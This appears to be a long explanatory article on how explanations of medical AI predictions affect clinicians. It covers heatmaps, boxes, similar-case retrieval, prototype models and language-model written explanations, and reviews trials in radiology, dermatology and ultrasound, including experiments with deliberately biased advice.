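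Twenty-eight psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants rated seven formats from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable):

| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with words highlighted | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptom areas | 3.71 |
| One written summary | 4.08 |
| Written summaries of several symptoms | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
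| Bar chart of symptom areas with one written summary | 4.32 |

The closest comparison of ungrouped and grouped contributions is between the two bar charts, where grouping raised the rating by about 1.5 points. But the grouped chart alone scored below all four formats that contained sentences. Those four scored significantly higher than both word-level formats and did not differ significantly from each other. Clinicians may want to know what the patient said about guilt, which a bar labelled "guilt" does not show.

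These ratings measure how understandable a format seems. The clinicians did not make decisions with the formats, and nobody tested whether they had understood the model. The questionnaire also described the system as more than 90% accurate and "very exciting", which may have raised all the ratings. The written summaries carry an added risk of error because a language model produces them. An automated check found that about 7% of their statements contradicted the source.

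### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned experts to grouped or ungrouped versions of the same model explanation and compared the accuracy of their decisions. In a related trial, 63 surgeons and physicians saw Shapley charts with and without a clinical explanation. The explanation added text without regrouping the features, and the trial mainly measured acceptance of the advice.

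Evidence from patient displays can't fill this gap, because a model's prediction may be wrong even when every measurement on the screen is right. For example, "kidney function +11" might appear for a patient whose creatinine has been high but stable for years. A doctor who knows this may see that the model has mistaken an old problem for a new one, which would have been harder to spot if the score were split between two short bars. Another doctor, who already suspected the kidneys, may take the single long bar as confirmation. Grouping could reduce the first doctor's over-reliance on the model and increase the second's, even though both would rate the display as equally clear.

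Such a trial would need to include both right and wrong predictions and collect many more decisions than most of these studies did. If grouping raised experts' accuracy from 82% to 87%, researchers would need about 820 independent decisions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

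## Marking images and showing similar cases

A model labelled the intensive-care patient's chest X-ray "pneumonia, 85%". The X-ray has no named features to rank or group, so designers mark part of the image or show other images beside it for comparison.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM, which computer scientists introduced in 2017, is one of the most common ways of making a heatmap. It works on convolutional networks, image classifiers that detect small learned patterns across a picture. For the X-ray, the software does the following:

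1. It runs the X-ray through the network. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, often with 7 by 7 cells. Each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image.
2. It takes the network's raw score for the label, here pneumonia, before the softmax turns the scores into percentages.
3. For each map, it calculates how much that score would rise if the value in a cell rose slightly, and averages the result over all the cells. This average is the map's weight.
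4. It multiplies each map by its weight and adds the maps together, cell by cell.
5. It replaces negative totals with zero, which leaves only the evidence in favour of the label.
6. It stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it, usually from blue (low) to red (high).

In symbols, with y for the score, A_k for map k and Z for the number of cells:

weight of map k = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂A_k(cell)

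heat(cell) = max(0, Σ weight of map k × A_k(cell))

Suppose a network had only two maps of four cells each. Map A responds to hazy texture and has a weight of 0.5. Map B responds to sharp edges and has a weight of −0.2, so sharp edges count against pneumonia.

| Part of the X-ray | Map A (haze) | Map B (edges) | 0.5A − 0.2B | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Upper right | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
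| Lower left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Lower right | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The lower right of the X-ray would be red, and a radiologist who looked there would find the haze.

But the addition in step 4 discards which pattern the network detected. A third map, for example, might respond to the wires of a heart monitor and have a weight of 1. If the lower right contained a wire (a value of 2 on that map) and no haze, its total would still be 2.0 and the heatmap would look the same. This is why people say heatmaps show which part of an image a model used but not what it detected there. Displaying the maps separately would not solve the problem, because the patterns have no names and people often cannot tell what they are.

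A Grad-CAM heatmap is also less precise than its smooth colours make it look. On an X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell of a 7-by-7 grid is 5 cm wide, so Grad-CAM cannot outline a 1 cm nodule. Software commonly rescales the colours so that the hottest area is always red, which can make a prediction with 51% confidence look as well supported as one with 99%.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes how highlighting part of an image can mislead an expert. Suppose a model diagnoses melanoma and highlights the lower left of a mole. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the model used it. But the model may instead have used a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark in the same area, which models are known to pick up on.

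### Boxes and named findings

A box or outline has a definite edge, unlike a heatmap that fades from red to blue. Developers usually produce boxes with a detection model trained on images where experts have drawn boxes. The box is part of the model's output. It marks where the model predicts something is, but doesn't explain how the model reached that conclusion. Marking a specific spot can be an advantage, since a radiologist can look inside the box and disagree.

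If an explanation names the finding, the expert knows what to look for in the image. Chanda and colleagues built a system that distinguishes melanomas from ordinary moles and explains its classifications in dermatologists' own terms. For example, "irregular pigment network" means that the fine brown mesh visible in a magnified mole is uneven, which a dermatologist can check by looking. Kaufman and Kirsh observed that radiologists explaining X-rays to each other also go from a region to a named finding before they reach a conclusion.

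Few systems name findings, partly because this takes extra labelling. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2022 review of 29 studies that explained models for magnified skin images. Only two studies used models that were readable by design, while the other 27 explained their models after the fact. Those two described what the model had learned across a whole dataset, which doesn't help a doctor assess a particular mole.

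### How much the explanation adds to the prediction

Several experiments tested experts alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with an explanation as well, which lets readers separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons judged gliomas (brain tumours) on 25 MRI scans. The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which calculates how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel and averages the result over slightly noisy copies of the scan. The experiment is one of only eight studies, about one in six of those covered, that the review rates as having a low risk of bias. Chanda and colleagues tested their named findings in a similar three-phase experiment with dermatologists.

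University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the third experiment, a 2023 trial with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. Half saw a model's predictions with heatmaps on the chest X-ray, and half saw only the predictions.

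| Accuracy | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gliomas, heatmaps | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Melanomas, named findings | 66.2% | 72.3% | no significant further gain |
| Respiratory failure, heatmaps | 73% | 76% | 77% |

The prediction accounts for most of the improvement in every row. The neurosurgeons made 875 readings in each condition, so the prediction added about 45 correct ones and the heatmap about seven. They always saw the heatmaps last, after the most practice with the task, and the heatmaps still made no significant difference.

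In the melanoma study, the explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, but not their accuracy. This result is more surprising, because the explanations used the dermatologists' own vocabulary and agreed closely with the reasons that dermatologists gave. An explanation that matches what an expert already sees may add little to what they know about the case.

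### Models with a deliberate bias

An explanation that adds little to good advice could still be useful if it exposed bad advice. The 2023 trial tested this too. The Hospitalist reports that each clinician worked through nine written cases: two without AI, six with it and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Some of the AI predictions came from models that the researchers had trained to be biased. One model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

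The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with working alone. With heatmaps, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, but the difference between the two drops was not significant.

The heatmaps contained evidence of the bias, because the model that relied on age highlighted bones, which lose density as people get older, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Sarah Jabbour, who led the trial, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Someone who knows only that bright areas matter could reasonably take a highlighted rib for imprecision, because many heatmaps are coarse. To recognise the bias, a clinician would have to think of bone density as a sign of age and then suspect that the model was using age as a shortcut.

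The design also made the bias hard to find. A tendency to diagnose older patients is a pattern across many cases, but each clinician saw only six cases with AI. The participants were not radiologists, who might have been more suspicious of a pneumonia model that focused on the skeleton.

A more recent experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, had the opposite result. Six breast radiologists at a cancer institute in Milan read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: alone, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category of suspicion.

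| Wrong recommendations that misled the radiologist | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation appeared before the radiologist's own reading | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Recommendation appeared afterwards | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heatmaps cut errors by about half, and the least experienced readers benefited most. This is the best evidence that heatmaps can protect experts from bad advice, but the heatmap session always came last, so the readers may have remembered some mammograms or grown warier of the system.

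The errors were also artificial, because the researchers altered the recommendation after the model had produced its own reading. If they left the heatmap unchanged, a mammogram that the model had classified as harmless could have carried a worrying recommendation beside a heatmap that showed nothing worrying, and an attentive reader could have noticed the contradiction. When a model makes its own mistake, the heatmap matches the mistake, as it did with the age-biased pneumonia model.

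### Retrieving similar cases

Showing similar cases lets a doctor compare one patient with others, which is how many doctors already think. The software finds the cases in four steps:

1. It passes every stored image through a neural network and saves the values from one of the last layers as a list of numbers.
2. It does the same with the new image.
3. It measures the distance between the new list and each stored one.
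4. It displays the closest images with their confirmed diagnoses.

Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. If the new X-ray's list is (0.9, 0.2), a stored pneumonia X-ray at (0.8, 0.3) is 0.14 away and a stored heart failure X-ray at (0.1, 0.9) is 1.06 away, so the software shows the pneumonia X-ray.

The distance between two images reflects whatever the network has learned to distinguish. Two X-rays could be close together because both lungs are hazy in the same place, or because both patients were lying down when the same portable machine took the images. The clinicians whom Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed were right to ask what "similar" should mean.

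Developers also have to decide which images the software searches. If it searches the whole archive and returns three pneumonias and two heart failures, the doctor can see from the mixture that the case is uncertain. If it searches only images with the predicted label, it will return five pneumonias for a prediction of pneumonia, whether or not that prediction is right. To catch a wrong prediction, the doctor then has to notice that the examples do not resemble the patient's image.

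Two-factor retrieval uses similar cases to check a diagnosis. The software displays past images that carry the label being checked, without heatmaps or other processing, and the clinician decides whether the present image belongs with them. A wrong diagnosis should be accepted only if it passes both the retrieval step and the clinician's comparison. In a 2024 experiment with chest X-rays, the method raised clinicians' accuracy, particularly among radiologists who were unsure of their own diagnosis. Radiologists compare X-rays every day, but few have training in reading heatmaps.

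Similar images do not always help. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes dermatology experiments in which clinicians did better with the prediction alone than with either similar images or heatmaps.

### Models that compare parts of images

In ordinary retrieval, the model makes its prediction and the software then looks for cases to show beside it. Nothing guarantees that those cases played any part in the prediction. A prototype model makes the comparison part of the calculation. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network:

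1. During training, the model selects a set of prototypes, each of which is part of a training image.
2. It compares every region of a new image with each prototype and keeps the similarity of the best match.
3. It multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds up the results for each label:

score for a label = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

Here s₁ is the similarity to the first prototype and w₁ is that prototype's weight for the label. If a region matches a stored patch of pneumonia with a similarity of 0.9 and the weight is 2, the match adds 1.8 to the pneumonia score. The display shows the doctor the two patches side by side, which amounts to the explanation "this looks like that".

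The sum is the model's actual calculation, so the contribution of each match is exact, like the height of a curve in an explainable boosting machine. The similarities are less transparent, because a neural network computes them. A doctor can see that the model scores two patches as similar, but not which feature it matched, such as texture, brightness or shape.

In a 2024 experiment, eight medical professionals sorted 100 EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) from intensive-care patients into six patterns, such as seizures. Their average accuracy was 47% alone and 71% with a prototype model, which displayed similar stored recordings to explain its answer. The participants never saw the model's answer without these recordings, so the answer alone could account for all of the gain.

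### Ten sonographers and a prototype model

Nicolson and colleagues did separate the two effects, in the same study that gave their definition of appropriate reliance. They adapted ProtoPNet to estimate the age of a fetus from one ultrasound image of its head. The model chooses one of 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide. It had 65 prototypes, far too many to show a clinician, so the researchers removed the small weights and retrained it. Four prototypes then accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, up from 42%.

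Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar (a doctor in specialist training) each judged 65 images in three stages, with at least a day between stages. They worked first without the model, then with its estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation used heatmaps and boxes to pair regions of the ultrasound with prototypes. Written instructions and videos explained how to read the pairs but not how to use them.

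| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimate significantly reduced the error, but the explanation did not reduce it further. Weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71, but not significantly. Only confidence rose significantly at both steps, though the rise at the third stage may have come from repeating the task.

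Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, six participants improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. One who improved said that seeing the area the model used had increased their trust and understanding. One who got worse said that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and stopped revealing its estimates. The participant whose error increased most said it was interesting to see how the model reached its answer.

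Some of these changes probably have little to do with understanding the model. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying it. The participant whose trust grew went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98%, and the one who lost interest dropped from 97% to 69%. For these two, the explanation seems to have been mainly a reason to follow or ignore the model. That can't explain everyone's change, because another participant also improved by 7.1 days while their agreement with the model rose only from 29% to 37%.

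Participants' age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, but those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error). A hospital could therefore ask its staff after a trial period whether the explanations help them, though the correlation is very uncertain with only ten participants. The correlation also conflicts with the eye-tracking simulation in intensive care, where physicians' ratings of an explanation did not match how often they looked at it.

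Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations did not fit the way sonographers work. Sonographers normally take a measurement, such as head circumference, and look it up on a growth chart. When they had to judge by eye, they used an average of 2.8 features per image, and each participant used about eight different features across the set. The model instead matched patches by visual similarity. One participant complained that a box sometimes covered the back of the skull and sometimes the forehead, although the fetus in the test image was not in the same position. The same participant said some highlighted areas had too much interference to judge with the naked eye, "but maybe the algorithm can".

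This is a plausible cause, but the study did not test it. None of the participants had used heatmaps before, so they might improve with practice. Nobody trains to estimate fetal age without measuring, so the participants also had no established routine for an explanation to match. Their willingness to use such models in their own practice fell from 4.3 out of 5 at the start of the study to 3.5 at the end.

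### Boxes compared with example images

Experiments with boxes have been more favourable to explanations. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave physicians eight chest X-rays with written advice, with or without annotations on the image. The physicians believed the advice came from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that annotations significantly improved the accuracy of internal and emergency physicians, but radiologists improved only slightly. Because the advice was correct, the experiment could only find benefits.

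A larger randomised experiment in 2022 included wrong advice. It had 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest from internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays and then saw diagnoses from a simulated AI, six of them right and two wrong.

Half of the physicians saw a box around the relevant area. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. The researchers called the boxes local explanations and the example images global ones, because the examples illustrate how the AI makes diagnoses in general. Three radiologists prepared both kinds by hand, so the experiment tested well-made explanations rather than the output of a real model.

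| | Box | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses with right advice | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Correct diagnoses with wrong advice | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes were significantly better when the advice was right. The difference was not significant when the advice was wrong, but the experiment had too few such cases to rule out a moderate difference.

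Two X-rays account for much of the advantage of boxes over example images. On one with a broken rib, 64% of physicians were right with a box and 46% with an example image. On one with a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest), the figures were 97% and 80%. The gap was 7.5 points across all eight X-rays, but 3.7 points across the other six. A broken rib is small and easy to miss, and an X-ray of another patient's broken rib does not show a doctor where to look in this one.

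When the advice was correct, physicians who were not radiologists did better with boxes than with example images only if the AI's stated confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was lower. But the researchers had deliberately made the lower-confidence explanations worse, with looser boxes and subtler examples. The result may therefore reflect the quality of the explanations more than the confidence score shown with them.

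The researchers also found that physicians aligned their diagnosis with the AI's faster when shown boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The physicians did not rate either kind of explanation as significantly more useful, so they seem to have been unaware of this influence.

If both differences in accuracy were real, boxes would still be the better choice whenever the model was right more than a quarter of the time, as any model worth using would be. With boxes, physicians made 7.5 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases than with the other kind of explanation when the advice was right, and 2.5 fewer when it was wrong. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and it can't show whether either kind of explanation is better than none, because every physician saw one.

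### Bleeding on brain scans

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) supports marking images, and it does test advice without annotations. In the study, 125 clinicians from ten countries looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each clinician read every scan three times in separate sessions: alone, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The order was random, which avoids the practice effects that complicate the mammogram and sonographer studies.

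Annotated advice made clinicians less likely to reject correct predictions and improved their performance, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final results in October 2026. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that 50 of the clinicians were radiologists and that correct annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with reading alone. With that increase, a clinician who gets 80% of scans right alone would get 88% right. The increase combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, so it can't be credited to the annotations alone. Correct annotated advice did not save a statistically significant amount of time (1.8 seconds per scan, p = .071).

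Under-reliance did more harm in this study than over-reliance, partly because the AI was right on 80% of the scans. Each clinician had 40 chances to reject good advice and only ten to accept bad advice. Someone who rejected 10% of the good advice and accepted 30% of the bad would make four errors from under-reliance and three from over-reliance, despite being three times as likely to accept bad advice as to reject good advice. With a less accurate model, over-reliance could do more harm.

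### When a mark makes the finding checkable

A mark may help mainly when it points to something the reader can confirm, which would explain some of the apparent contradiction between these results. Fresh blood is bright on a CT scan, so a clinician who looks at the marked spot can usually see whether it is there. But no one can tell a fetus's age by looking at a highlighted part of its skull.

| Output and mark | What the reader can check at that spot | What remains open |
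|---|---|---|
| "Rib fracture", with a box | Whether the edge of the bone is broken | Whether there are other injuries |
| "Melanoma", with "irregular pigment network" | Whether the mesh is uneven | Whether an uneven mesh means cancer in this mole |
| "Pneumonia", with a heatmap over the lower lung | Whether the area is hazy | Whether the haze is infection, fluid or collapsed lung |
| "30 to 32 weeks", with a heatmap on the skull | Almost nothing | The age |

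In the first row, checking the mark nearly settles the question, much as seeing a wall across the highlighted route did in the maze experiments. In the third, the mark only shows the radiologist where to look. The radiologist confirms that the area is abnormal, which they might well have noticed anyway, and still has to make the diagnosis. The danger is that they mistake finding haze in the red area for confirming pneumonia.

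This account does not fit every result. An uneven pigment network is fairly easy to check, yet naming it did not make dermatologists more accurate. It is also easy to sort experiments into rows that fit the account once their results are known, and no trial has varied how easily an explanation can be checked while keeping the images and advice the same.

Even when a mark can be checked, readers may not check it. One of the eight X-rays in the 2022 experiment was normal, but the simulated AI wrongly diagnosed pneumonia in part of the left lung. Only six of the 28 physicians shown a box recognised that the X-ray was normal, compared with 11 of the 28 shown an example image. These numbers are too small to show that boxes made the error worse, but the box did not prevent it. Faint haze is hard to rule out once someone has drawn a line around it, especially for a doctor who seldom reads X-rays.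 Readers can therefore use a mark to check the AI's diagnosis only if they can recognise both the finding and its absence.

Even for such a reader, the check covers only what the model has marked. The breast-screening readers in the NHS experiment could find cancers without help, but when they had AI prompts, they missed many more of the cancers that the AI had failed to flag.

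## Written explanations and summaries from language models

A box on an X-ray shows a doctor where to look, but a written explanation can also name the finding and describe how it supports a diagnosis. A language model can write such an explanation for almost any output, and the explanation can be fluent even when the diagnosis is wrong.

### Where the reasons come from

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each based on the prompt and the text so far. If it gives a diagnosis before its reasons, the reasons cannot have influenced the diagnosis. If it writes its reasoning first, which researchers call chain-of-thought, the reasoning can influence the diagnosis, but a single phrase in the prompt might still determine the diagnosis whatever the reasoning contains.

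The link between a written explanation and how the prediction was made is weaker still when one model explains another's prediction. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. They gave its diagnosis to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and asked it to explain the diagnosis, but not to judge whether it was right. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's calculations, so its explanation could describe features of the photograph that fit the diagnosis but could not report which features the classifier had used.

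In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) connected the classifier and the text generator more closely. The classifier turns a chest X-ray into a grid of numbers and predicts a label from it, and the generator receives both the grid and the label. The generator was trained on sentences from radiology reports that link a finding to its evidence, so it learned what radiologists write about a finding, not how the classifier arrived at the label.

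A developer can test how much a language model's explanation depends on the prediction being right by changing the prediction. If a chest X-ray was labelled "pneumonia", for example, the developer could tell the language model that the label was "heart failure" and ask for a new explanation. If the new explanation is as convincing as the old one, doctors can't use these explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

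An explanation can contain only true statements and still support a wrong diagnosis, so Kayser and colleagues distinguish factual correctness from both faithfulness and plausibility.

### Three formats for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format of a written explanation matters. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short written description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

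The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The gains below are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Advice | Radiologists | Average length | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – | – |
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
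| Five diagnoses, most likely first, each with a short justification | 30 | 209 words | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those given the bare diagnosis (P = .040) and 9.7 points more accurate than those given the list (P = .004). They did not rate the advice they received as noticeably more helpful than the other groups did.

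The difference between the formats was not always as clear as their names suggest. In one case, a woman had a mass in her right eye and signs of cancer elsewhere. The "bare" advice went through the findings and ended with a diagnosis, while the "step-by-step" advice opened with the diagnosis and then gave reasons. Those reasons cannot have produced the diagnosis, because GPT-4 wrote them after it. Most of them also restated the written description, so a radiologist could check them against it without finding out whether GPT-4 had read the scan correctly.

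### One more correct diagnosis in 20

GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 15 with the bare format. With the list format, the first diagnosis was right in 13. Everyone in a group saw the same 20 pieces of advice, so one extra correct diagnosis helped the whole group. The researchers also left some randomness in GPT-4's answers, so a second run might have ranked the formats differently.

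By a rough calculation, changing the advice from wrong to right in one of the 20 cases could account for a small or a large part of the 7.2-point advantage over the bare diagnosis. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, about nine in ten radiologists gave the same one. When the bare diagnosis was wrong, about three in ten repeated it, so at most seven in ten could have been right. The change would therefore raise accuracy by 20 to 90 points on that case, or by 1 to 4.5 points across all 20.

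By the same calculation, additional wrong first diagnoses could explain nearly all of the advantage over the list. The list's first diagnosis was wrong in three more cases, and radiologists repeated its wrong first diagnoses at least 63% of the time. Correcting those three cases would add 8 to 13.5 points, and the observed advantage was 9.7 points.

Spitzer and colleagues dealt with this problem in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the bare diagnosis (P = .016). This is the best evidence that the format itself helped. But the adjustment treats a correct diagnosis as equally valuable in every case, although it helps much more in a case that radiologists would otherwise get wrong.

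They also compared the groups using only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong:

| Advice | Correct answers in these cases |
|---|---|
| None | 77.6% |
| Bare diagnosis | 89.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 94.0% |
| List of five | 95.8% |

Step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect, and the list did slightly better. The researchers note that this comparison leaves out cases in which the advice made more of a difference. The comparison also has little statistical power because it includes few cases and scores near 95% leave little room for improvement. The percentages fit whole numbers of answers only if eight or 16 cases remained.

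The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's step-by-step advice was better than no advice, but weaker evidence that the steps themselves helped. After adjusting for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the researchers describe the advantage over a diagnosis alone as significant only at the 10% level (P = .081). They also report the same figures for another comparison, so one of the two is probably a mistake.

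### What radiologists did with wrong advice

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice and correct the model's errors. They base this on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4:

| GPT-4's advice | Bare diagnosis | List (first diagnosis) | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
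| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists repeated far fewer wrong diagnoses when shown step-by-step reasoning than when shown the list, but about as many as when shown only the diagnosis. So there is no sign that the steps helped them notice errors.

The second row is also hard to reconcile with careful checking. Radiologists accepted 94.0% of the correct diagnoses that came with a wrong explanation, but if they had used the steps to judge the diagnosis, faulty steps should have made some of them doubt it. The steps may have reduced under-reliance by making correct diagnoses more persuasive. This helped here because GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, but it would be harmful with a poor model.

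The high figures for the list are surprising, since doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from considering others. The list may also have had more tempting errors, because the cases with wrong diagnoses differed between formats.

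### Laypeople judging moles

Xu and colleagues ran their dermatology experiments with two groups and published the final version of their paper in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Participants judged each of 12 photographs twice, once with the AI and once without. With the AI, they saw the classifier's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heatmap, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or text from GPT-4V. Unlike in the radiology experiment, the prediction did not depend on the explanation's format.

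The first group was 623 laypeople who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles after a short tutorial on the warning signs. The classifier was right about 10 of the 12 photographs. With its help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%.

| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
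| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by another 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects held for other models, the explanations would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

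In one case, the classifier labelled a photograph of an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation included the statement "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are asymmetric too. A layperson who checked the statement against the photograph could have found it reasonable and become more confident in the wrong label.

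### Physicians with little accuracy to lose

The second group was 153 primary-care physicians with an average of six years' experience. They had the much harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph, without any medical history. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin. The researchers chose photographs so that the classifier would be right about 79% of the time, although in testing it had averaged only 48% across the four conditions.

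Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by 21.5 points on average:

| Display | Gain in correct first diagnoses (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 25.8 |
| With heatmap | 21.6 |
| With similar images | 21.0 |
| With written explanation | 17.7 |

Physicians gained least with the written explanations, 8.1 points less than with the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant. The preprint gives P = .268 in its text and .205 in a table. The confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better, so the experiment does not rule out a small benefit from the explanations. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same gains from the published version and notes that the difference was not significant. Zewe's *The benefits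 of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, but does not mention that the difference was not significant.

Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist bad advice. But the physicians' accuracy without help was only 11.5%, so it could not fall much. They judged about 380 photographs that the classifier got wrong, and without help they would have been right about only 44 of these, or 11 for each kind of display.

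Accuracy also stays the same when a physician switches from one wrong diagnosis to another. Suppose a patient has lymphoma of the skin, and a physician first types "eczema" but switches to "psoriasis" because the AI suggests it. The physician has followed the AI, but both answers are wrong. To measure resistance, the researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

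The published abstract, reproduced in Stanford University's *All Publications*, states that physicians benefited whether or not the AI was right. The preprint's figures do not show a benefit from wrong predictions, because accuracy changed by 0 to 2.1 points and none of the changes was significant.

The physicians also didn't use much of the AI's good advice. Their first diagnosis was right about a third of the time, although the AI was right about 79% of the time. Their accuracy counting all three of their diagnoses rose from 16.1% to about 60%, so many of them seem to have listed the AI's suggestion below their own. That is sensible if they would then test for several conditions, but not if they would treat only the first.

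One apparent advantage of written explanations was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. A physician who knows when they are likely to be wrong can refer those patients to a dermatologist.

### Judging before or after seeing the AI

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's prediction. Some made a diagnosis first and revised it after seeing the prediction. The others saw the prediction first, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the prediction hidden.

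After both rounds, the order made no significant difference to accuracy. The groups differed by half a point among laypeople and two points among physicians.

"Deferential" participants, who were right only about photographs that the AI also got right, were more common when participants saw the AI first. The increase averaged 8.4 percentage points among laypeople and was 19 points among physicians with written explanations, but neither was significant. The preprint's abstract still says that showing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, while the published abstract says only that it "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". Columbia DBMI still describes physicians as noticeably more likely to defer when they saw the AI first.

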